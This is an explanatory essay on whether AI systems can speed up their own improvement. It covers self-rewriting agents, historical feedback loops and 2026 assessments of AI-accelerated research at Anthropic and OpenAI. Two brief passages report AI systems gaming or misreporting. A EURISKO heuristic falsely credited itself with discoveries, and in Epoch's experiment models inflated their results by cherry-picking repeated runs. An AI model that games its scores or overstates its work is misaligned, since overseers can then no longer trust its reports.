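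Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared models before and after this training by giving each one many attempts at every problem. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the original models caught up and then solved more problems when allowed dozens or hundreds of attempts. The researchers concluded that the trained models were mostly using reasoning that the original models could already produce, and that training had eliminated some rarer solutions.

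A made-up example shows how both results can occur together. Suppose the original model has a 1% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. After training, it nearly always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the score rises from 1% to about 80%. With 256 attempts per problem, the original model solves 92% of the problems and the trained one still solves 80%.

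Two replies appeared within months. For one, researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wider range of tasks, including logic puzzles. They reported that it learned to solve some problems that the original model could not solve in any number of attempts. The gains were largest where the original model had been weakest. This suggests that some earlier training runs were too short or too narrow to add new abilities.

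Xumeng Wen and colleagues questioned the measure because, with hundreds of attempts, a model can reach a correct final number through faulty reasoning, especially if the answer is a small whole number. When they counted an answer as correct only if the reasoning was also correct, the trained model stayed ahead on competition mathematics no matter how many attempts each model had.

The original finding is therefore good evidence that short training runs often make existing abilities more reliable, but not that reinforcement learning can only do this. AlphaGo Zero, for example, began with random moves and reached a level of play that would not have appeared in any realistic number of random games.

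Training that only makes a model more reliable at each step can also give it new abilities, because long tasks consist of many steps. A model that gets each step right half the time completes a 20-step task about once in a million attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time. Some of the tasks that become feasible this way could be parts of AI research, and completing them would contribute to the next round of improvement.

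### Programs that rewrite their own improver

Getting better at tasks doesn't necessarily make a system better at improving itself. Liu and colleagues distinguish the thing being improved from the "improver", the mechanism that proposes, tests and selects changes. A system could become much more capable while its improver stayed the same. The claim that a system's own level limits what it can build is therefore easiest to test in systems that also change their improver.

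The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a theoretical system, the Gödel machine, that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change is beneficial. Useful proofs of this kind are extremely hard to find for real software, so later systems try a change and measure the results instead.

Eric Zelikman and colleagues built an early example, the Self-Taught Optimizer, in 2023. Older programs such as EURISKO edited their own rules without a language model to write the new code. The Self-Taught Optimizer begins with a short program that asks a language model for several improved versions of another program, scores them and returns the best one. The researchers then gave this improver its own code to improve. They scored each improver by how well the programs it produced could work out a hidden rule from examples that included errors.

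The average score rose as the program went through successive rounds of self-improvement with GPT-4, but fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. The improvers that GPT-4 wrote used established search methods, such as keeping several candidates at once or combining parts of good solutions. The researchers also tried one of the improved versions on five tasks it hadn't been developed for. On a type of logic puzzle, the original improver's solutions scored 21% on average, and the improved version's scored 75%. On a problem about dividing networks, the scores were 59% and 74%.

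This is some of the clearest experimental support for a minimum level of capability, because the same loop improved results with one model and worsened them with others. But the minimum fell between two models that OpenAI released within months of each other, so it was not a barrier for long. The loop also found better ways to use GPT-4 without changing the model itself, and that kind of improvement probably runs out.

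The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies self-improvement to a complete coding agent. The agent consists of a fixed language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment) and the code that gives it tools and instructions. In each round, the system selects an agent from an archive, and that agent studies a record of its failures and edits its own code. The new version joins the archive if it can still write and edit programs. Keeping many versions lets the system return to an older one whose changes didn't help at first but might lead to improvements later.

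After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test built from real software bugs, up from 20% at the start. On Polyglot, which tests programming in several languages, the best score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The researchers also ran two restricted versions on SWE-bench.

| Version | Final score | Gain over the starting 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50% | 30 points |
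| The original agent makes all the changes | 39% | 19 points |
| No archive, so each agent builds on the latest one | 23% | 3 points |

The second row is the best evidence here about the feedback loop. When the improver stayed at its original level, the system achieved almost two thirds of the full gain. Letting improved agents make the later changes added 11 points. So a more capable agent was a better improver, as the own-level claim predicts, but the archive made a bigger difference. The runs were expensive and the comparison uses only a few of them, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

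Later systems address weaknesses in how the Darwin Gödel Machine selects agents. An agent's own score on coding problems is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be, so the Huxley Gödel Machine rates each agent by how well its descendants perform. The Red Queen Gödel Machine (2026) lets the tests improve along with the agents, but keeps them fixed for a period at a time so that scores remain comparable. According to Zhang and colleagues, no deployed system has yet convincingly shown an open-ended loop in which it keeps getting better at improving itself.

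## What evolution, economic history and computing show

Because AI offers no long-running example of self-improvement, both sides of the debate also argue from older cases. Brains, economies and computers have all improved enormously, but they differ in how much each improvement helped produce the next.

### Human evolution

Natural selection produced human intelligence without having any itself. This disproves the strongest form of the own-level claim, that nothing can produce something more intelligent than itself. It also shows that a process can make up for a lack of intelligence with enough time and enough failed attempts.

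Evolution is very slow, though. By Yudkowsky's formulas, a mutation that raises an animal's average number of offspring by 3% has only about a 6% chance of spreading through a population of 500,000, and if it does spread, that takes about 875 generations. An engineer can put a 3% improvement into the next version, and can also plan ahead. Evolution has hardly ever produced a freely rotating wheel, because the intermediate forms are useless, but a person can imagine the finished wheel and work toward it. This supports a modest version of the scarce-input claim, in which intelligence saves a great deal of time but isn't indispensable.

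Yudkowsky also uses the fossil record to argue that improvements to the brain didn't get rapidly harder to make. About 3.2 million years passed between *Australopithecus*, an early relative of ours, and *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and modern humans. If the second step had been ten times as hard as the first, it should have taken much longer. He acknowledges that named fossils are arbitrary markers, but he thinks a graph of brain size over time looks straight or curves slightly upward.

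Natural selection didn't become more intelligent as it produced more intelligent animals, so its record is evidence about how hard it is to increase intelligence, not about feedback. If a process makes steady progress with constant effort, its steps probably aren't getting harder. The record is relevant to the Hard Intelligence Hypothesis, which the own-level argument for slow progress depends on.

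One objection is that selection for intelligence may not have been equally strong throughout. Small differences in intelligence probably mattered more for survival once our ancestors competed through tools, language and alliances. If selection became ten times as strong, intelligence could have kept rising at the same pace even if each gain was ten times as hard to achieve.

Yudkowsky agrees that selection for intelligence almost certainly increased, but replies that mutations with very small benefits hardly ever spread. A mutation with an advantage of 0.3% has a 0.6% chance of spreading and needs about 8,750 generations to do so. If the benefit of each mutation had fallen sharply, human evolution would have slowed drastically, and it didn't.

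But this reply is about how many more offspring a mutation brings, rather than how much intelligence it adds. Yudkowsky allows one exception, in which people competed for the cleverest mates, so a slight mental advantage brought a large reproductive one. The exception is broader than he suggests, because anything that strengthens selection for intelligence has the same effect. If selection becomes ten times as strong, a mutation with a tenth of the mental effect spreads just as fast. The fossil record is therefore only moderate evidence against a steep rise in difficulty.

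Luck may also complicate the evidence from evolution. We could only be studying this question on a planet where intelligence evolved, so we would see a successful history even if success was extremely unlikely. Yudkowsky illustrates this with people who have five hours to pick five locks, each of which usually takes much longer than that. The few who succeed will have spent about the same time on each lock, on average, even if one is ten times as hard as another. Similarly, very unlikely evolutionary steps should be spread fairly evenly over Earth's history. The change from *Australopithecus* to modern humans took only a few million years, which is too short for it to be one of these steps, but the origin of complex cells might be one.

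The analogy between human evolution and AI is loose in other ways. Language came very late in human evolution, while AI systems could write fluently before they could do many things a mouse can. The fossil record also has no evidence about intelligence above the human level, which is the range a takeoff would cover.

### Kremer's account of population growth

Having modern brains was not enough for humans to make fast progress. According to *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture*, anatomically modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years, and their technology hardly changed for almost all of that time. Some researchers think the modern brain is only 40,000 years old, but even that leaves tens of thousands of years of very limited progress.

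One thing those early humans lacked was numbers. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, the economist Michael Kremer (1993) combines two old ideas. The first is that more people have more ideas, and everyone can use an idea once someone has had it. If each person is equally likely to invent something, the growth rate of technology is proportional to population. The second is that for most of history, people had more children whenever technology let them produce more food, so population grew in step with technology. Together these give

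dP/dt = cP²

where P is population and c is a constant. This is the equation from the first section with a feedback exponent of 2, the same as in Solomonoff's series of ever faster computers. Each time the population doubles, its growth rate doubles too, and the next doubling takes half as long.

Kremer tested this on estimates of world population going back a million years. He found that population grew about 0.52 percentage points a year faster for each additional billion people. The table compares that pattern with some of his figures.

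| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year over the following period | Growth the pattern implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 0.002% |
| 1 | 170 | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% | 0.14% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.47% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 2.3% |

He also compared regions that had no contact with one another before about 1500. If his model is right, larger regions should have started with more people and therefore progressed faster, and he found that they did.

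The pattern broke in the second half of the twentieth century. Population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen to about 1%. If the pattern had held, a world of more than eight billion people would be growing at about 4% a year. Kremer attributes the change to people having fewer children once they become rich enough. Technology kept improving, but it no longer produced a matching increase in the number of people who could improve it further.

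This matters for AI because a company can still turn extra income into more AI researchers by buying chips to run them on. The history suggests that such a loop can accelerate for a long time but stops when any one of its links breaks.

Kremer's pattern can also hold when ideas get harder to find. In one version of his model, each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, so the same number of people produces slower and slower percentage growth. The feedback exponent then falls from 2 to about 1.67, still well above 1.

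The loop bears on the own-level claim because the system's present level strongly affected how fast it grew. But the system was humanity as a whole, and its members didn't become more intelligent, so the loop is a better analogy for running more copies of an AI than for building a smarter one. It also gives only limited support to the scarce-input claim. A larger population has more people to think, but also more to farm, trade and make lucky discoveries, and Kremer's figures can't separate these effects.

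Economic output shows a similar pattern. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a model with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. He found a feedback exponent of about 1.55, so each doubling of the economy takes about 68% as long as the one before. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* gives a range of 1.5 to 1.75 for the exponent.

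Taken literally, Roodman's model predicts that output will become infinite, with a median date of 2047. He doesn't believe this will happen, but he doesn't think it makes the fit worthless. He is more puzzled by how steady recent growth has been. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, and standard economic models produce steady growth only if economists build it in as an assumption. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and could speed up sharply or collapse.

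### Doubts about the early figures

The evidence for a long acceleration in economic growth depends on figures that may be little better than guesses. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) traces Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but finds almost no evidence that this continued an earlier trend, so it could have been a one-time change.

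Most of Kremer's figures before 1900 come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, the economic historian Timothy Guinnane (2021) describes most of the atlas's estimates before 1500 as little more than guesses. For Burma, the atlas cites a count of houses in 1783 and censuses from 1871 onward, yet it gives populations back to 400 BC. It also gives more than a third of the countries exactly the same population growth between the years 1 and 1000.

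The estimate for the year 1 is especially important. By Kremer's numbers, world population grew 2.5-fold between then and 1500. At that rate it would have grown about 450-fold over the previous 10,000 years, but the estimates show only 43-fold growth, so growth seems to have sped up. If 255 million people were alive in the year 1, instead of 170 million, growth would have been slightly slower after that date than before it. In the discussion under Garfinkel's post, Paul Christiano points out this sensitivity and says the real errors could easily be larger.

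McEvedy and Jones wrote that they preferred their figure for the year 1 partly because it fitted an "exponentially rising curve." Kremer argued that such smoothing would weaken his case, since a true exponential curve has a constant growth rate. That is generally true, but their figure for the year 1 is low, which makes earlier growth look slower and later growth look faster, and so helps his case.

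Garfinkel fitted Kremer's data only up to 1700 and found it consistent with a feedback exponent anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.5, a range that includes ordinary exponential growth (an exponent of 1). Roodman replies that Garfinkel's main target is Kremer's exact value of 2, while any exponent above 1 would imply acceleration. He also concedes that his own model, fitted to data up to 1700, gives only about a 10% chance of output as high as it was in 1820. He finds it plausible that growth sped up in separate episodes and that no more will follow.

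Christiano still prefers continuous acceleration with a lot of random variation, because it is simpler than a series of separate jumps and he thinks it fits the data since 1500, which are better. Garfinkel lists many differences between farming and industrial economies, including fossil fuels, modern finance and organized research. Christiano answers that a long list makes a sudden jump less likely, unless there's some reason for everything on it to change at once. *A note on historical economic growth*, a Cold Takes blog post, calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. That seems fair, so nobody should rely on a precise exponent from ancient data.

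### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson describes the same history as a few long periods of steady growth separated by jumps. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fits world output with three modes, each with its own doubling time:

| Mode | Output doubles every |
|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years |

The industrial figure is the model's predicted speed of growth once the transition is complete. When Hanson wrote, world output was doubling about every 15 years.

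Growth within a mode is exponential, so the feedback exponent is 1 and a larger economy doesn't grow at a faster rate. Growth accelerates when a new mode, or way of growing, replaces the old one. Hanson suggests that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, in which case the economy's present level matters mainly as a threshold.

The two jumps in the table made growth about 250 and 140 times as fast. Another jump of similar size would make output double every one to two and a half weeks. This estimate extrapolates from very few cases, and its narrow range is little indication of its accuracy. Still, rejecting Kremer's smooth acceleration in favor of separate modes is not in itself a reason to expect slow growth. Roodman notes that if each new mode led quickly to the next, the series would also end in a singularity.

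A new growth mode may also be visible before it affects the whole economy. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took about a century to double. The economy later sped up to roughly the same pace. However, Hanson says most fast-growing activities never speed up the whole economy, because they slow down when the rest of the economy can no longer supply what they need.

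### A compiler that compiles itself

Computing has smaller loops that are easier to examine. A compiler is itself a program, so it can translate its own code into machine instructions. Suppose its developers add a technique that makes every program it compiles run 30% faster. They first compile the new compiler's code with the old compiler. The result contains the new technique but still runs at the old speed, because the old compiler produced it. They then use this version to compile the same code again, and the second version runs 30% faster.

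A third round changes nothing, because the first and second versions follow the same rules at different speeds and so produce identical output. The developers of GCC, a widely used free compiler, therefore test it by compiling it three times and checking that the second and third versions match.

The loop stops because running faster doesn't make the compiler produce better code. Some compilers could gain slightly more by using the time they save to search for further improvements. If a 30% gain in speed led to another 3%, that led to another 0.3%, and so on, the total would level off at about 34%.

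A compiler's speed has hardly any effect on its next improvement, so the own-level claim is almost false of compilers. But the scarce-input claim may well be true of them, because improving a compiler takes new techniques, which people have to think of. An AI that could invent techniques would contribute to its own improvement in a way that a compiler doesn't.

### EURISKO

EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed around 1980, was a more serious attempt. His earlier program AM had explored mathematics with a fixed set of heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as looking at extreme cases of an interesting idea. It rediscovered concepts such as prime numbers, but its heuristics became less useful as it moved further from its starting point. Lenat designed EURISKO to treat heuristics like any other concept, so it could use them to modify one another and themselves.

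In 1981, Lenat used EURISKO to design a fleet for a national tournament of the space-combat game *Traveller*. The fleet won, and another EURISKO fleet won the next year under changed rules. But Lenat had regularly reviewed the program's results and removed the bad ones, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first victory.

The program also had trouble judging its own heuristics. One got a high rating by adding its name to the list of heuristics credited with valuable discoveries, although it had contributed nothing. In time, changes to the heuristics stopped producing further useful changes. Lenat decided that the program lacked common-sense knowledge, and in 1984 he started Cyc, a project to enter such knowledge by hand.

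EURISKO is a closer test than a compiler of the claim that a system's own level of intelligence limits how fast it can improve, because EURISKO could change the rules it used to make changes. There are at least two possible explanations for why it stalled. It may have been too weak to find enough good changes, as Yudkowsky's prediction about systems that get stuck would suggest, or each change may have been harder to find than the last. The Self-Taught Optimizer improved with GPT-4 and got worse with weaker models, which gives some support to the first explanation. Lenat's own explanation was that EURISKO lacked knowledge, so on his view even a better mechanism for self-improvement would have stalled without more knowledge.

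### Chips that help to design chips

The third loop has run for decades. An engineer who placed one transistor a second would need about an hour to finish the best circuit of 1972 and 3,600 years to finish the best one of 2022. Engineers instead use software to arrange the parts and check the design, and this software runs on earlier chips.

Chip progress stayed roughly exponential even though faster chips sped up the software used to design new ones. One reason is that the design work also grew. If each generation has twice as many transistors, the software has at least twice as much to do, so a computer that is twice as fast takes about as long as before. The feedback mostly offset this rising difficulty. Without it, progress would probably have slowed, so steady growth doesn't show that a feedback loop is weak.

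The other reason is that design software is only one part of the work. Suppose a new generation takes 24 months, and engineers spend two of them waiting for software. Even infinitely fast computers would cut the total only to 22 months, because people still have to decide what to build and solve manufacturing problems. The industry also needed far more research effort over time to keep up its pace. Since this outside effort was growing, the loop's own feedback exponent must have been below 1.

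The analogy with AI depends on which of these limits AI would remove. AIs working as engineers could do much of the thinking that people now do, so a larger share of the work would speed up with each generation, but they would still have to wait for factories.

### Why bursts of mutual improvement run out

In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a collection of the two writers' posts, Hanson gives a general account of loops in which tools help improve one another. He says one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first to improve the second. Sometimes these relationships form a circle, in which A aids B, B aids C and C aids A. When the circle is short and the relationships are strong, the tools can improve together very quickly. But these bursts usually end soon, and Hanson counts at most three in history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

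A circle of tools that improve one another usually isn't enough to sustain a burst of improvement. Suppose each tool passes on half of its improvement to the next, so a 10% improvement in A gives 5% in B, 2.5% in C and 1.25% back in A. Counting all later rounds, A improves by only about 11.4% in total. The burst continues only if the gain that returns to A is at least as large as the one that started it, and a single tool that passes on too little can prevent this.

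Hanson's main historical example is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build better tools, then use those tools to build even better ones. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few people have had such a head start on an important technology. But the tools didn't make the team dramatically more productive, even at improving its tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

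In *Friendly Teams*, Hanson doubts that a few more key insights would have helped Engelbart's team. Good tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them. He asks why anyone should expect a small team of AIs to do what Engelbart's team couldn't.

Yudkowsky answers that the cases differ in how quickly a system's output becomes an input to its next improvement. Engelbart's tools made it easier to write, find and share documents, but people still had to think of the next tool with the same brains. If a team spends a fifth of its time on tasks that better tools can speed up, even tools that cut that time to zero would make the team only 25% faster. An AI that improved its own thinking would speed up a much larger share of the work.

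This is a good reason not to treat Engelbart's failure as a direct forecast for AI. It's a weaker answer to Hanson's point about small improvements, because many of those come from people using a tool and discovering what is wrong with it. A large number of AI agents could do some of that testing, especially for software that only other AI agents use. Engelbart's inventions eventually became part of everyday computing, but that took a whole industry several decades.

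## Whether AI research speeds up as the AI doing it improves

Engelbart's team had better and better tools but still did all the thinking. AI companies now give part of the thinking to their own models, so we can check directly whether research gets faster as those models improve. METR, the nonprofit that measures AI time horizons, has made the most thorough attempt to check this.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

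METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held around fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They took no payment, and they did not ask for or receive access to try Anthropic's unreleased models.

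In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only tasks with clear instructions and a result that someone can grade. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores on the index rose before and after October 2025.

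| Analysis | Pace after October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% interval around the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of models and the assumed distribution of task difficulty. Changing that distribution gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The benchmark data therefore show that progress sped up, but only roughly by how much.

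METR suggests that the 1.4 figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The baseline may also be too low, because Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025. If its normal pace was 20% higher than the baseline, the 1.9 figure would fall to about 1.6.

The estimate also depends on whether unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could show a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with progress at the same pace before and after. Such a jump might come from one good idea or one large training run, and wouldn't show that research had become faster. Adding the newer internal models makes a one-time jump less plausible and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

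Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has steps of equal size, so "twice as fast" might partly result from the choice of index. This objection is weaker for a sudden change of pace than for a gradual one. Any smooth change of scale stretches the progress made in the month before October 2025 and the month after it by nearly the same amount, so a doubling of pace between those two months stays a doubling. But METR compared averages over 19 months and about 12 months, and the first and last models in that period are far enough apart for the scale to matter.

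### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, several intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the part of METR's assessment most relevant to whether intelligence is the scarce input, since people like Chollet and Vinding predict that shortages of other inputs will soon limit progress. But Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding, so outsiders can't tell whether METR measured, for example, how long experiments wait for chips, or relied mainly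 on what staff expected.

There are some reasons to trust METR's judgment anyway. It could disclose that a redaction mattered, even where it couldn't describe the contents. Mowshowitz also says that METR's team hadn't expected much acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But METR acknowledges that it could lose future access by criticizing redactions. One team member had also discussed a role with Anthropic, received an offer during those talks, and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

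Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

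### How much of the speedup comes from AI

A faster pace is evidence of a feedback loop only if AI caused it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. It thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the speedup in October 2026 to AI. If progress was 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Applying the same share to the lower figure of 1.4 gives about 1.3.

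The 80% figure is a guess by people who saw evidence that others can't see. Anthropic's staff had no agreed view. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. The second account describes a labor shortage that AI has relieved, and suggests that the company had enough compute for at least some of the extra experiments.

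Staff reported a much larger effect in informal Slack polls, estimating on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had criticized Anthropic for relying on a staff survey, citing its small sample, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

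Still, a 12-fold gain for individuals could be compatible with a twofold gain for the company. Cotra (2026) works through the calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Capability comes from both training compute and better algorithms. If each used to supply half the growth, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If algorithms used to supply two thirds of the growth, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speedup and AI's share of it.

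Second, better algorithms come from experiments as well as labor. If the two count equally and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, research speed grows with the square root of labor, so making research 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labor. Faster progress has also used up some of the easier ideas, so Cotra raises the estimate to about 10.

This is close to the 12 in the polls, but the match isn't strong evidence because the answer depends heavily on the weight given to labor. The range of 4 to 9 becomes 3 to 5 if labor counts for two thirds and experiments for one third, and 8 to 27 if labor counts for one third.

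The calculation does help test the scarce-input claim. If METR is right about the pace and about AI's share of it, more thinking speeds up AI research even when compute grows no faster than before. In that case, Chollet's statement that brains were never a significant bottleneck is false for AI research, and the lowest estimates of the elasticity are wrong too. At an elasticity of 0.5, with equal weights, unlimited thinking could only double the speed of research on algorithms, but Cotra's first step requires that research to go 2.5 to 3 times as fast for a full doubling of progress. However, if the true speedup is only 1.3 times, research on algorithms has to go only about 1.5 times as fast, and an elasticity of 0.5 is possible.

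The same calculation implies that intelligence is far from the only scarce input. When researchers get ten times as much done, progress only doubles in speed, because it is also limited by experiments and training compute, and because new ideas get harder to find.

Counts of code also point to a speedup. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers contributed eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier period, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) estimates what the eightfold increase implies, assuming that each line is as good and as concise as before. In every standard economic model he tried, coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree. Kwa's assumption is a large one, since AI often writes more code than a task needs.

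### How much research AI does by itself

The companies also publish estimates of how much work AI does without people. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and those models could have the same blind spots as the ones that did it.

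If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go 1.35 times as fast. For research to go nearly twice as fast, AI must also help a great deal with the work that people still lead. This fits METR's finding that AI mostly assists researchers and can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, though staff told METR that they saw "signs of life" there.

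Two data points six months apart are weak evidence of when the share will reach 100%. If it rises by another 25 percentage points every six months, it will reach 100% around February 2028. If the odds instead keep multiplying as they did between February and August, when they rose from about 1:99 to 26:74, the share will be above 90% by February 2027. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd that falls between these, in which Claude is plausibly near full automation of Anthropic's research by the end of 2027.

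In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that the company's agents had completed 46% of the research tasks staff gave them in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time at complex code for running models.

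How these rates affect the pace of research depends on how long it takes to check whether the agent succeeded. Suppose a task takes a person three hours. The researcher first gives it to an agent, then checks the result, and does the task by hand if the agent failed. The table shows the average time the researcher spends on the task.

| Agent's success rate | If checking takes 30 minutes | If checking takes 90 minutes |
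|---|---|---|
| 23% (all tasks, March) | 2 h 49 min | 3 h 49 min |
| 25% (complex code for running models) | 2 h 45 min | 3 h 45 min |
| 46% (all tasks, October) | 2 h 7 min | 3 h 7 min |
| 79% (monitoring training runs) | 1 h 8 min | 2 h 8 min |

The same rise in capability can speed up research when the agent's work is quick to check and do nothing when checking is slow. The improvement between March and October raises the time saved from 11 minutes to 53 if checks are quick, but an agent that succeeds 46% of the time still loses a little time overall if they are slow.

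The comparison over time is also an imperfect measure of how much the agents improved, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over. The figures understate the improvement if researchers gave agents harder work in October than in March, and overstate it if researchers had learned which tasks agents are good at.

OpenAI doesn't treat these figures as a measure of overall progress. In an earlier post, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had met its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also warned that AI research has many potential bottlenecks, so the overall pace would probably lag behind the growth in code and experiments. People still set priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue.

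### Tests of invention and judgment

Choosing what to work on is harder to measure, and the tests that attempt it give much less impressive results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that covered a whole research project. Epoch asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new method for the later stages of training. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the published method.

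By a generous count, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it made training much slower, and Epoch put the figure at 15% after correcting for that and excluding gains that broke the task's rules. The method also seems to have come from older methods the model had access to. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. Random variation raises the best score even when a method is useless. If repeated runs differ by a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above average. Both models predicted this inflation in their reasoning. A researcher who used these agents would have to check everything, so the work belongs in the slow column of the table.

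Two newer models had probably seen the human method during training, but still couldn't match it. GPT-6 Astra rebuilt part of it and got the highest score of any model. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but stopped after several negative results. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are bottlenecks.

This was a single, difficult task. Epoch chose a published method that had worked, while most human research projects don't produce anything comparable. If one project in ten does, most human teams given one attempt would also have failed. Epoch also notes that models have improved quickly, and that these did far better than models from a year earlier would have.

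Kirgis and colleagues got a similar result in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results.

METR's own tests show the same contrast. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's time-horizon measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

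Baig, Joren and Benton tested judgment more narrowly in *TASTE* (August 2026) by asking models to choose the better of two safety research proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, chance shifts a score by about five points, so even 60% is only weak evidence of any skill. When Sarah Wang repeated the test on newer models in November, two scored near chance and one scored below it.

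The rerun matters more for the feedback loop than the original score. The newer models are much better at mathematics and programming. If they are no better at telling good research proposals from bad ones, capability can grow a lot without improving one of the abilities the next round of research depends on.

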